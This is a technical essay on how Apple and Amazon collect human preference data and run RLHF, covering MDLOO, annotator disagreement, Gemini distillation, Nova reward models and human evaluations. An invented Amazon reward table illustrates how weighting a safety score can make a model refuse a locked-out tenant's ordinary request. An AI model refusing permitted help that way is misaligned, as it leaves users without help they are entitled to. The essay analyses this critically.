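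Apple's contribution is to combine leave-one-out advantages with a mirror descent update. Ahmadian and colleagues, who credit the leave-one-out estimator to a 2019 paper by Kool and others, had applied it to RLHF without any limit on the size of a step. Tomar and colleagues had tested mirror descent on simulated robots. Apple cites both. Later papers use similar algorithms. LOOP, which *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* uses to train language-model agents, puts leave-one-out advantages inside PPO's clipped objective, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) does the same for image generators. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) penalizes distance from the model that produced the samples, as Apple does.

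### Does MDLOO beat PPO?

Apple states that MDLOO worked better than PPO "in our setting", but doesn't say by what measure, by how much, or how carefully it tuned PPO. MDLOO drops PPO's critic and also replaces its clipping with a KL term, so even a table of scores for the two algorithms wouldn't show which change helped. Apple would also have had to test versions with only one of the two changes.

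The best outside evidence for leave-one-out on human preference data predates Apple's report. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters on public comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the results against reference responses. These are the win rates:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
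| Whole response as one action, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Leave-one-out has the best result in every column. Its lead over the running average is consistent with what Apple found, although it also had more responses per prompt to learn from. The 32-point lead over PPO in the last column is somewhat suspect. The PPO model's dialogue responses averaged about 16 tokens, against 61 for leave-one-out, so its training run probably went badly. That supports the complaint that PPO is hard to tune, but it is weaker evidence of how a well-tuned PPO would have done. The researchers didn't check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

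The same experiments give a reason to doubt that the mirror-descent part of MDLOO mattered much. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly improved the results. A language model that has already been through SFT changes slowly during RLHF, so limiting the size of each step makes little difference. Tomar and colleagues found that mirror descent had a higher average score than PPO on all six of their robot tasks, sometimes by a wide margin (4,834 against 1,490 on one walking task), but such controllers start untrained and change a great deal. If MDLOO did beat PPO at Apple, the leave-one-out advantages were probably the main reason, unless Apple took many gradient steps on each batch.

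Later studies mostly use tasks with checkable answers, and their results are mixed. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in maths problems, which could explain why algorithms without a critic do so well. But when they replaced the critic with a better estimate, made by sampling several continuations from each intermediate step, the result outperformed PPO, RLOO and GRPO. So treating a response as a single action does lose useful information, at least in maths, but PPO's critic isn't accurate enough to recover it.

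*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared algorithms for training models that answer questions by searching. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither a critic nor a group average, was the most accurate overall. PPO trained stably, while GRPO often collapsed, which the paper attributes to noisy group averages. The comparison didn't include leave-one-out (RLOO), but that method also relies on a group average. Two other papers report tiny differences between algorithms. On an arithmetic puzzle, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports scores of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports 65.7% for RLOO and 65.3% for GRPO at locating items on a screen.

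None of these studies includes Apple's mirror-descent step. They make it plausible that Apple got better results without a critic, but give no reason to expect the same on every task.

### The human evaluation

Apple measured how much people liked the finished models with a general evaluation of 1,393 prompts, covering areas such as writing, coding, maths and safety. Raters didn't know which model had written which response. Apple's on-device model beat Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on 47.7% of prompts, tied on 24.2% and lost on 28.1%, despite being about a quarter smaller. The server model beat GPT-3.5 on 51.5%, tied on 27.4% and lost on 21.1%. With this many prompts, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

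Apple's summary that graders preferred its models over competitors' models overstates the results. The on-device model lost to Llama-3-8B more often than it won (38.3% against 29.7%), and the server model lost more often than it won against two of its five opponents.

The results also can't show whether MDLOO or the committee helped, because Apple's models differ from Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5 in pretraining, SFT data, size and much else. A fair test of the algorithm would train two copies of one SFT model, one with PPO and the other with MDLOO, using the same reward model and the same number of sampled responses, and have people compare the two.

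Apple's models may also have had an advantage in Apple's own evaluation. Apple emphasised instruction following both in its preference data and in the evaluation, so its models had trained towards something close to the standard the raters applied. That is reasonable if the standard reflects what Apple's users want, but raters following another company's guidelines might have ranked the models differently. The on-device model Apple tested also differed slightly from the one on people's phones. Apple evaluated it at full 16-bit precision, then compressed it to about 3.7 bits per parameter for release. With a small adapter to recover lost quality, the compressed model kept about 95% of the uncompressed model's score on one instruction-following benchmark.

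The win rates are now outdated. GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-mini are old models, and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled its third-generation models from Google's Gemini. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), outside researchers ran benchmark tests on Apple's server model. With five worked examples in the prompt, it did noticeably worse than Apple had reported. When they asked it to reason step by step without examples, its score was between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. The researchers attributed the discrepancy mainly to differences in setup, and found a larger gap between Apple's model and the leading competitors.

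## Apple's 2025 report and 2026 models: annotator disagreement and a shorter account

In its July 2025 report, Apple disclosed how often its human graders disagree, which it had not done a year earlier. In random samples of the preference data, graders' preferences differed in about 20–30% of cases. Apple also explained how it had changed its choice of training prompts in response. Otherwise, it described preference training in less detail than in 2024. When Apple announced its next generation of models in June 2026, it described post-training (everything after pretraining) in one sentence.

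### Where graders disagreed

Apple writes that the disputed prompts were usually subjective, difficult or obscure. Hypothetical examples are a request for a moving poem, a request for a long proof and a question about a little-known tax rule. Graders also tended to disagree about which response was better when they had trouble judging how helpful the responses were overall.

Annotator disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be, and the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose two graders label every pair and disagree on 25% of them. If all pairs are equally contested, the more popular response in each must win about 85% of votes, since 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 is roughly 0.25. A perfect reward model would then match an individual grader about 85% of the time. If graders are instead evenly split on half the pairs and unanimous on the rest, two graders still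 disagree on 25% of pairs, but a perfect reward model would match an individual grader only 75% of the time.

Apple doesn't state how many people judged each pair, and the meaning of the 25% figure depends on that number. With three graders per pair, and any split counted as a disagreement, 25% would put the ceiling at about 91% if all pairs were equally contested. Apple also doesn't give the sample sizes or say whether it counted trivial differences, such as two graders marking opposite responses as "negligibly better".

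The disagreement rate allows a rough check on the soft-label targets in the 2024 report. If those targets are right, a second annotator should reject 5% of "significantly better" verdicts, 15% of "better", 25% of "slightly better" and 35% of "negligibly better". An overall rate of 20–30% fits these targets if most pairs were close, but if annotators marked most pairs as "better" or "significantly better", the targets understate disagreement. Apple hasn't published how often annotators used each level, and in 2025 it says only that it trained the reward model in a similar way to before.

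### Choosing prompts by cohesion

Apple responded to the disagreement by choosing its reinforcement learning prompts more selectively. It trained a separate reward model just to select prompts, with extra heads for what it calls cohesion. The method relies on a label for the overall helpfulness of each response. Apple's 2024 appendix doesn't list such a label, but the label resembles the overall satisfaction score in the leaked rater guidelines.

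There are two measures of cohesion:

- **Ranking cohesion** is whether the annotator's choice between two responses matches the order in which the model would put them, judging by the helpfulness it predicts for each.
- **Overall helpfulness cohesion** is whether the helpfulness label that the annotator gave a response matches the helpfulness implied by the model's reward for it.

In the earlier example of the tenant's question about the deposit, the annotator chose the careful answer, A, and labelled it very helpful. If the model predicts that A is more helpful than B, the ranking is cohesive. The helpfulness label is not cohesive if the model's reward for A corresponds only to "somewhat helpful".

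Both measures compare a person's label with a model's prediction, not with another person's label. They measure how predictable the labels are, which usually goes along with agreement because random labels can't be predicted. But annotators who all prefer long answers, even when they are worse, are also very predictable. And if every annotator spots a subtle legal error that the model misses, their labels will score as inconsistent even though they agree perfectly. Selecting prompts by cohesion would tend to keep the first kind of prompt and drop the second.

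Prompts for reinforcement learning don't need human labels, so the heads presumably learned to estimate how cohesive the labels on a new prompt would be. Apple then searched among prompts with similar meanings and picked those with the highest cohesion scores in their neighbourhood. An example with invented scores shows why it would search locally:

| Topic | Prompt | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | Can a landlord charge for scuff marks? | 0.90 |
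| Renting | How much notice must a landlord give before a visit? | 0.88 |
| Renting | Is my landlord being unfair? | 0.60 |
| Poetry | Write a four-line birthday rhyme that mentions a cat | 0.70 |
| Poetry | Write a moving poem about my grandmother | 0.45 |

Picking the highest score in each neighbourhood keeps a request for a poem in the training set, the one with the most definite requirements, whereas picking the two highest scores overall would leave only questions about renting. So the method preserves the range of topics but still favours, within each one, the requests that depend least on taste. Apple doesn't give the size of a neighbourhood, the weight of each cohesion measure or the number of prompts it kept.

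It does report the gains:

| Test | What it measures | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | Hard user requests, judged by a language model | 4% |
| AlpacaEval | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by a language model | 7% |
| Agent Sandbox | Use of software tools over several turns | 10% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 7% |
| Math500 | Mathematics problems | 5% |
| Human graders | Overall satisfaction, in various locales | 1.3–2.0% |

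The baseline was the previous version of Apple's text-only dataset, used to train a text-only model. It is hard to credit the whole gain to cohesion, because Apple doesn't explain how it built the older set or whether the two were the same size, and the new one may have been drawn from a better pool of prompts. A comparison with a random selection from the same pool would have settled this. It is also unclear whether the gains are percentage points or relative changes.

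The gain in the human evaluation is the smallest in the table, though the scales differ too much for a strict comparison. Several of the larger gains are on tests with right answers. This may be because prompts with predictable labels tend to have definite answers, so selecting them gave the model more practice at that kind of task.

### Noise or opinion

Whether Apple was right to favour these prompts depends on why the graders disagreed. If two graders disagree about whether a difficult proof is correct, at least one of them is wrong. The reward model is also trained on their mistakes, so its scores on similar prompts are unreliable, and training the language model on those prompts can make it worse. Dropping them removes noise, but hard prompts are often the most useful for training, and a developer could instead pay for graders with the right expertise. For mathematics, Apple largely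 avoids the problem by checking answers automatically.

But two graders can disagree about the poem without either making an error, since one may like rhyme and the other may find it childish. Apple's evaluation of its 2025 models allowed for such differences. Graders checked whether a response sounded native to their locale. An answer about sport for a British user, for example, should use "football" and not "soccer", so an American and a British grader could disagree about that answer and both be right.

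But keeping contested prompts wouldn't necessarily serve the minority better. Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm condolence message and 40% a restrained one. If a reward model learns this split exactly, it gives the warm message a reward 0.41 higher. If both messages are equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the best solution to the KL-penalised objective makes the warm message about 58 times as likely as the restrained one, so the model would write it 98% of the time. Ordinary preference training can therefore turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, and leaving the prompt out at least avoids directly training the model to do this.

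The omission also affects the model's other responses, because a model trained mostly on requests with predictable labels applies what it learned from them to the rest. If annotators consistently reward short answers to factual questions, condolence messages may get shorter too, without anyone having asked the recipients what they prefer.

Apple's selection applies to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Nothing in its description suggests it also removed the disputed comparisons from the reward model's training data, so the minority's labels may still have influenced that model. But with a single reward for everyone, those labels could only weaken the majority's preference. To respect the disagreement, Apple would need to know which people disagreed and train the model either to respond differently to different users or to ask them what they want.

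The remark about helpfulness suggests that much of the disagreement was noise. Apple's graders tended to disagree where grading was hard, and people with firm but opposite tastes should have little trouble grading a response. But Apple doesn't explain how it measured difficulty. If it counted a response as hard to grade when graders gave it different helpfulness grades, opposite tastes would produce the same pattern.

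A developer could separate the two causes of disagreement by showing graders the same pairs again some weeks later. A grader who reverses the choice was probably unsure, while graders who stick to opposite choices have different opinions. Apple reports no such test. The rise in average satisfaction doesn't show which cause is responsible, because an average can rise while a minority becomes less satisfied.

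### The rest of the 2025 recipe

Apple applied RLHF after supervised fine-tuning to both the on-device and the server model, updating all their parameters, including those of the part that processes images. It used four groups of prompts with two sources of reward:

| Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|
| Text, including languages other than English | Reward model |
| Images with text | Reward model |
| Mathematics | Automatic check of the answer |
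| Science and mathematics questions with images | Automatic check of the answer |

The reward model was meant to improve helpfulness and instruction following, and the checks were meant to improve reasoning. Human labels therefore shaped only part of this stage, and we don't know how much because Apple doesn't give the proportions of the four groups. Apple's training system can also take rewards from running code or from an AI judge, but neither appears in the recipe.

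Apple writes that it "continued" to use REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) as its main RLHF algorithm, although it named MDLOO in 2024. Apple may have dropped the mirror-descent step, or it may use RLOO as a loose name for both versions. It does not explain the change or compare the two in the 2025 report.

The question matters more because Apple had made its training system asynchronous. One group of machines generates responses, calculates their rewards and stores both in a buffer, while another uses the buffer to update the model. The generators load new weights only occasionally, so some responses come from a slightly older version of the model than the one in training. That is when a penalty for moving away from the older version could be useful. Apple reports that the system performed about as well as its synchronous predecessor with 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less compute time, which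 suggests that stale responses did little harm.

For both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, Apple sampled English and multilingual data in a ratio of 80:20. The models support 16 languages, so if the multilingual portion were split evenly, each language other than English would make up a little over 1% of the data. Both portions mixed human-written and synthetic material. Apple doesn't state whether it trained the reward model on comparisons in every language or relied on the model generalizing from English.

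In human evaluations, the models trained with RLHF beat the SFT versions by a ratio of 16 wins to 9 losses, or 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Apple gives this ratio in its discussion of multilingual training, without the number of ties or prompts. The comparison is still the most direct evidence in any of Apple's reports that preference training improved a model, because the two versions differ mainly in that stage. It doesn't isolate the effect of human labels, since the stage also included the automatically checked problems.

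Apple also used GPT-4o as an AI judge to evaluate progress in each language. It collected hundreds of prompts per language from native speakers, after raters had reported that translated prompts sounded unnatural. It then adjusted the judge's instructions until the verdicts agreed well with human ones. Apple doesn't describe using these verdicts as training labels.

### Correcting a model in the middle of a task

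Preference labels are poorly suited to tasks with many steps. If a model calls eight tools and fails, a low grade for the final result doesn't show which call was wrong. For these tasks, Apple built a platform where annotators work with a model in a simulated software environment, with tools and databases that people filled with realistic contents.

The annotator starts with a request. The model calls tools until it produces a final response, and the platform then shows the annotator every call, every result and the response. If something went wrong, the annotator can return to any earlier turn, correct the mistake and have the model continue from there. The platform also restores the databases to their state at that turn. The annotator can add further requests until the task is complete.

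Suppose a tenant asks the model to email the landlord and set a reminder for two weeks later. The model finds two landlords in the contacts and emails the previous one. The annotator goes back to the contact search, which also undoes the email, and picks the current landlord. The model then sends the email and sets the reminder itself.

The result is a tree whose trunk is a complete, correct sequence of steps and whose branches are the abandoned attempts. Apple can use the trunk for supervised fine-tuning. A branch and the trunk share a history up to the correction, so together they could also serve as a preference pair about a single decision, with writing to the current landlord preferred over writing to the previous one. Apple mentions only the supervised use. It doesn't report how many tasks annotators completed or how often two annotators would have corrected the same step.

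The 2025 report is the first in which Apple gives a figure for annotator agreement. On the rest of the disclosure checklist, it is less informative than its predecessor. Apple describes the amount of preference data only as "a large volume" of text and image comparisons. It no longer mentions the model committee, so readers don't know which models wrote the responses, and it still gives no information about the annotators' instructions or pay.

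### The 2026 models

Apple's announcement of its third-generation models on 8 June 2026 has even less about training. Apple writes only that it expanded post-training by "combining supervised fine-tuning with multi-stage reinforcement learning". The announcement doesn't mention a reward model, comparisons for training or annotator agreement. Apple lists "dedicated studies" and synthetic data among its data sources but doesn't define either. The studies might cover paid preference labels, and the synthetic data might cover text from Google's models.

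The June announcement promised a technical report with updated evaluations and benchmarks later that summer. Searches in early December 2026 found no such report. In a blog post of 25 October, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) notes that Apple had not published a model card for AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of the two on-device models, and compiles one from outside measurements. The June announcement appears to be Apple's fullest account so far of how it trained these models.

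Apple is much more forthcoming about human judgments of the finished models. In-house graders assessed instruction following, truthfulness and presentation, and compared the new models with their 2025 predecessors. AFM 3 Cloud is the main server model, and AFM 3 Core the smaller on-device one:

| Comparison | New model preferred | Old model preferred | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
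| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |

The remaining comparisons were presumably ties. Without them, the new server model won 88% of text comparisons and 80% of image comparisons, and the on-device model won 66% of text comparisons. For the on-device model on images, Apple gives only a share without ties, just over 61%. This is a weaker result than the server model's 80%, and it exceeds the server model's 37.8% only because that figure includes ties.

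Graders also scored responses one at a time. AFM 3 Cloud improved on its predecessor by about 36% in overall satisfaction and 21% in instruction following. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable model, scored about 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud for satisfaction with text and 14% higher for images. These are relative changes, and Apple doesn't publish the underlying scores.

A win of 64.7% to 8.7% is too lopsided to dismiss, even though the number of prompts isn't given. But all the comparisons are with Apple's own older models. In 2025 Apple also compared its models with competitors' models, and its server model did worse than GPT-4o. The results also don't show what better preference data contributed, because the architecture, pretraining, post-training and Google's involvement all changed.

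Apple repeats in the announcement that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. That policy may be changing for people who consent. In October 2026 MacRumors found signs of a setting called "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence" in a beta of Apple's television software. According to its description, the setting would let Apple collect consenting users' text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to help improve its foundation models. It's unclear from the description whether Apple would train on these interactions or have annotators label them.

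### Gemini and the origin of the preferences

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year partnership. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describes the deal as making Google's Gemini models the basis of Apple's. At its June keynote, Apple described its new models as developed with Google using the technologies behind Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026).

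At a press briefing afterwards, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, also said at the briefing that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". The quotation comes from MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

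The remark seems to describe distillation, though the word doesn't appear in it. The phrase "distillation-based" is MacRumors' own, but *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* attributes it to Subramanya. The executives also didn't rule out a closer relationship. AppleInsider concluded that Gemini had helped through distillation and training and that the models are otherwise Apple's. 9to5Mac reported a different reading by Jason Cross of Macworld, who thinks the four models are customised versions of Gemini. Federighi's statement is compatible with both readings, because Google could have supplied a model that it doesn't deploy to customers.

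The one piece of physical evidence is the vocabulary of AFM 3 Core Advanced. Simon found that the model uses the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, whereas Apple's 2025 models had a vocabulary of about 150,000. A shared vocabulary would be expected if Apple had started from a Google model. But it also makes distillation easier, because the student can learn the probability its teacher gives to every possible next token, and not just the finished text. Apple states that all its new models began from "a common initial foundation" but does not explain where that foundation came from.

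On either reading, preferences from outside Apple probably shaped the models. Google has used RLHF to train Gemini, so Gemini's answers reflect the preferences of Google's annotators and the guidelines they followed. If Gemini answers the tenant's question with three warnings and a suggestion to see a lawyer, a model that Apple trains to imitate that answer learns a degree of caution that no Apple annotator chose. In 2024, by contrast, Apple's distillation used its own committee of models and a reward model trained on labels collected for Apple.

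How strong this influence was depends on details Apple hasn't disclosed. "Outputs" could mean a few thousand solutions to difficult math problems, where taste hardly matters, or millions of everyday answers, or even Gemini's judgments as an AI judge. The order of training also matters. Reinforcement learning with Apple's own reward model could have corrected tendencies the model learned from Gemini, if it came last. But Subramanya's wording faintly suggests that the refinement came last, in which case Google's preferences would have had the final influence.

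AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the most demanding requests, is the model least is known about. Subramanya's remark about Gemini's outputs covered only the other four models. He said Cloud Pro's quality is similar to that of Gemini's frontier models, but Apple hasn't explained whose labels, if any, it used to reach that quality.

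## Amazon's Nova reports: human preference data named but not described

The first Nova report has two sentences on how Amazon trained its text models after pretraining, and the second-generation report has none. Both reports give much more detail about the people who judged finished images, videos and voices. The other sources on Amazon's preference training are short statements about safety, answers to a Stanford questionnaire, and documents for customers.

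### Two sentences on post-training

In the first report, Amazon writes that after pretraining, the models "iteratively" went through a series of fine-tuning stages. These included SFT on instructions paired with demonstrations and training a reward model on human preference data. Finally, Amazon used "methods like" DPO and PPO to align the models with human preferences in both quality and responsibility.

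This describes the text models Pro, Lite and Micro. For the image model Canvas and the video model Reel, Amazon mentions only pretraining and fine-tuning.

"Human preference data" could mean comparisons or grades. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which contains Amazon's answers for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives more detail about Nova Premier, a larger first-generation model that Amazon launched in April 2025. Amazon trained Nova Premier's reward model with "a pairwise cross-entropy loss", so the labels either were comparisons or were converted into them. The phrase fits both the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and Apple's soft-label version, so it is unclear whether Amazon used the strength of a preference.

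### How DPO and PPO might fit together

DPO trains directly on comparisons, while PPO needs a reward model. Amazon names both and doesn't explain how it combined them. At least four arrangements fit its description:

- Amazon ran DPO on its stored comparisons, then PPO with a reward model trained on the same comparisons.
- It ran PPO first and used DPO afterwards, perhaps on a smaller and newer set.
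- It used DPO for some models and PPO for others.
- The reward model picked the better response in new pairs, and DPO trained on those. Annotators would then have influenced both methods only through the reward model.

For Premier, Amazon told Stanford that final alignment used DPO and PPO, which makes the third arrangement less likely. Amazon listed DPO first but didn't say that DPO ran before PPO.

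Using the same comparisons twice could exaggerate a preference. In the earlier example of the condolence message, the exact solution turned a 60% preference for the warm version into odds of about 58 to 1. Suppose DPO reaches that solution, and PPO then starts from the DPO model, uses it as the frozen copy and has a reward model that learned the same rewards:

> after DPO: π₁ ∝ π₀ · e^(r/β)
>
> after PPO: π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^(r/β) = π₀ · e^(2r/β)

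The warm message is now about 3,300 times as likely, the same result as one round of training with β cut in half. If PPO instead penalizes drift from the original SFT model, the warm message is again 58 times as likely after the second stage. Real training doesn't reach these exact solutions, but the calculation shows why the choice of comparisons and frozen copy matters.

Swapping the two methods would not change this calculation, but it could matter in practice because DPO usually trains on older responses and PPO on fresh ones.

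Amazon also doesn't explain what it means by "iteratively", including how many rounds it ran and whether annotators labelled new responses in each. Apple, by contrast, described collecting new comparisons from each committee of models.

### Safety labels and red-team findings

Amazon organises its responsible-AI work around eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and controllability. It turned these into detailed design objectives, drawing on laws, voluntary frameworks and commitments to customers. The objectives would be a natural basis for annotators' instructions, but the report includes neither the objectives nor any guidelines for labelling training data.

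For the five dimensions that govern model behaviour, Amazon used both SFT and RLHF. The report mentions these kinds of material:

| Material | Stated use |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in several languages, with one or more turns | SFT |
| "Helpfulness/harmfulness studies" | Choosing the mix of SFT data |
| Human preference data | RLHF |
| Examples similar to failures found in evaluation or red teaming | Later rounds of SFT and RLHF |
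| Examples from an internal data annotation team | Safety benchmarks |
| Adversarial prompts collected with subject-matter experts | Safety benchmarks |
| Red team's feedback on patterns of failure | Guiding the next stage of development |

The fourth row describes the clearest link between red teaming and training. If a red teamer got the model to write a landlord's letter threatening a tenant with an invented law, Amazon might collect similar requests, such as one for a letter threatening an employee, and have annotators compare an honest letter with a deceptive one. But Amazon doesn't say how it found similar examples, how many it used, or whether people labelled them.

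Amazon also automated part of the search with a method called FLIRT. People supply prompts that may provoke a prohibited response, and a language model writes more like them. The prompts that work become examples for the next round, so a few human-written prompts can grow into a large machine-written set. Amazon says it used the method to find and correct faults, but doesn't say what share of its training data these prompts make up.

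One outside firm, ActiveFence, wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Amazon reports these as test prompts, not as training examples or comparisons.

During RLHF, Amazon "also provided" a reward model specifically for responsible AI. The wording suggests that a general reward model was in use as well, and the way Amazon combined the two would affect how cautious its models became. Suppose a tenant who is locked out asks how to open the door without a key. These are invented rewards:

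| | Instructions | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| General reward | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Responsible-AI reward | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Sum with the responsible-AI reward tripled | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Simply adding the scores ranks helping the tenant above refusing, but tripling the safety score first reverses the order. Amazon publishes no weights for the scores, and it may not have added them. It could instead have used the second model only for prompts that looked risky.

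*Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, a company blog post from Amazon Science, adds that the responsible-AI reward model was trained on internally annotated data and that the preference data for RLHF included examples from previous evaluations. Amazon also told Stanford that the responsible-AI reward model's data was annotated internally. This is the closest the company comes to identifying the annotators behind its training data, but "internally" could mean employees or contractors, and the statement doesn't cover the general reward model.

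If an old test prompt enters the training data and stays in the benchmark, a good safety score no longer shows that the model can handle unfamiliar requests. Amazon says it kept updating its internal benchmarks to avoid overfitting, which would reduce the problem, but it doesn't say whether it removed from them the examples it had trained on.

### The annotators who judged finished models

Amazon's human evaluations are far better documented. For Nova Canvas, Amazon used about 1,000 prompts and hired annotators through an outside vendor. The annotators saw images from Canvas and a competitor in random order, without knowing which model made each one, and judged image quality and fit with the prompt separately. On quality, Canvas beat OpenAI's DALL·E 3 by 54.5% to 39.1%. Its lead over Google's Imagen 3, 48.2% to 46.5%, is too small to mean much with about 1,000 prompts.

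The Nova Reel evaluation used about 700 prompts and a stricter procedure. Annotators trained on examples from experts and had detailed guidelines for each quality they judged. Expert annotators checked 5–10% of every batch, and the vendor used their feedback to correct the other annotators. Three people judged each pair of videos, and a majority vote decided the result.

The Nova 2 report describes a similar test of images from Nova 2 Omni, a model that produces both text and images. Amazon wrote and released 1,000 prompts to test features such as human figures, lettering and physics. The annotators again came from an outside vendor, received standardised training and didn't know which model had made which image. With ties counted as half a win, Omni scored 63.3% against Flux-1 Kontext [pro], but 42.3% against GPT Image-1 and 39.2% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Amazon left out every prompt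 for which either model's filters blocked the image, so blocked images don't lower a model's score. It doesn't say how many prompts it left out.

Amazon even prints the annotators' instructions for the voice model Nova 2 Sonic. The English test used 200 short spoken conversations from a public benchmark. For the other languages, Nova 1 Pro wrote the users' lines and a vendor recorded people speaking them. Annotators heard each conversation twice, with a different model responding each time. The instructions read, "Please rate which of the two responses you prefer." Annotators could add comments and were told to ignore the length of the pause before the response.

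Such detail lets readers check Amazon's conclusions. Amazon claims in the introduction that Sonic surpasses OpenAI's GPT-Realtime in conversational quality in English, French, Italian, German and Spanish. But the appendix, which has results for every voice, shows that the feminine German voice scored 49.8% against GPT-Realtime and the feminine Italian voice 48.4%. With 200 conversations and one vote on each, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Amazon collected several votes per pair, which narrows the margin somewhat, but the 53.9% for the masculine American voice could still be close to a tie. Sonic clearly lost in Portuguese, where the masculine voice scored 26.3%.

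The appendix also shows that Amazon instructed all three models to be warm and playful, but only Sonic to respond "with a human touch" and add emotion, wit and empathy where suitable. Annotators who chose the response they preferred may have been rewarding the effects of that extra instruction. Nobody outside Amazon can check the training comparisons for a similar problem.

Amazon also counted votes differently in the two reports. If annotators had split two to one in Amazon's favour on every pair, the majority rule used for Reel would give a score of 100%, while the averaging used for Sonic would give 67%. Amazon doesn't publish how often annotators agreed in either test.

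Measured against the disclosure checklist, the contrast with the training data looks like this:

| Fact | Human evaluations | Training comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 700 to 1,000 prompts for images and video; 200 English conversations | Not disclosed |
| Prompts | Mostly public benchmarks or prompts Amazon released | Some from earlier evaluations; the rest not disclosed |
| Models that wrote the responses | Named | Not disclosed |
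| Label scale | Choice of one response, or a tie | Not disclosed |
| Annotators | An outside vendor's | "Internally annotated" for the responsible-AI reward model |
| Instructions | In full for speech; summarised for images and video | Not disclosed |
| Pay and conditions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Agreement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Human and AI shares | All human | Not disclosed |
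| Release | Omni's image prompts, but no individual votes | Not released |

Amazon doesn't explain the difference. A published win rate is a claim about a product, and Amazon probably describes its method because customers have little reason to believe the claim without knowing how the rate was measured. Amazon doesn't use the training comparisons to back a public claim like this, and competitors could learn from them.

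The Nova 2 report doesn't describe post-training in its main text or its appendices, which contain test prompts, settings and the Sonic evaluation. Amazon writes that its approach to responsible AI is similar to the one it used for earlier models, and that red-team findings "directly informed model refinements prior to release". Amazon doesn't say whether those refinements involved new human labels, other training data or only changes to filters.

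### Amazon's answers to Stanford

The 2025 index gave developers a direct opportunity to fill these gaps. Amazon scored zero on all three indicators about new human-made data:

| Indicator | What it required | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The top five sources by volume, such as an internal team or a named vendor | Three "feedback methods": reward modelling, RLHF and red teaming |
| Instructions | The instructions given to each of those sources | Not public, though Amazon does "state publicly that we create guidelines" for training annotators |
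| Labour practices | Pay, any country with at least 25% of the workers, and labour protections | Not public |

Stanford CRFM judged that Amazon had described what the data was for but not where it came from. A brief disclosure would have been enough, as the index's sample answer is one sentence naming an internal annotation team and an external vendor.

Amazon also confuses training methods in its answer on sources. It describes "reward modeling" as training models to understand human preferences with techniques like DPO and PPO, and lists RLHF as a separate method. But neither DPO nor PPO trains a reward model, and PPO belongs under RLHF. Amazon correctly separates reward model training from DPO and PPO in another answer to the same questionnaire, so the mistake looks like careless drafting rather than evidence of an unusual method.

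The answer on instructions seems to rely on statements about evaluation, although the indicator was about data used to build the model. In the first Nova report, Amazon says it created guidelines to train annotators, but only where it describes how people judged Canvas and Reel.

A developer could have earned the index's point for labour practices even by admitting that it didn't know how its data workers were treated, but Amazon didn't say that either. It gives no reason, such as a vendor's contract or a commercial secret, for withholding any of the three facts.

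In other answers, Amazon says it doesn't train its models on prompts or responses from Bedrock, the cloud service through which businesses use Nova. But it keeps users' interactions on its public Nova website and may use them to develop and improve its services, "including artificial intelligence models". Some prompts in the preference data could therefore come from visitors to that site, but Amazon doesn't confirm this. No third party has direct access to the training data.

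Amazon also says its post-training focused on writing code, retrieving information, understanding video and documents, calling software functions and carrying out multi-turn tasks. Developers can check much of this automatically, such as by running the code, so human comparisons may have mattered less there than for tone or safety. Amazon doesn't say how it divided the work between human comparisons and automatic checks. It also left blank a question about how much its safety training and other safeguards had reduced risks, so outsiders can't tell what the responsible-AI reward model achieved.

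### Service cards and the 2026 models

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes "service cards" that explain a model's intended uses and limits to customers. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, dated 2 December 2025, states that Amazon adjusted the model's weights through SFT and RLHF to bring it closer to the company's "design goals". The Nova 2 report omits this fact. The card does not describe the comparisons or the people who made them, and it lists the Nova technical report as one source of further information.

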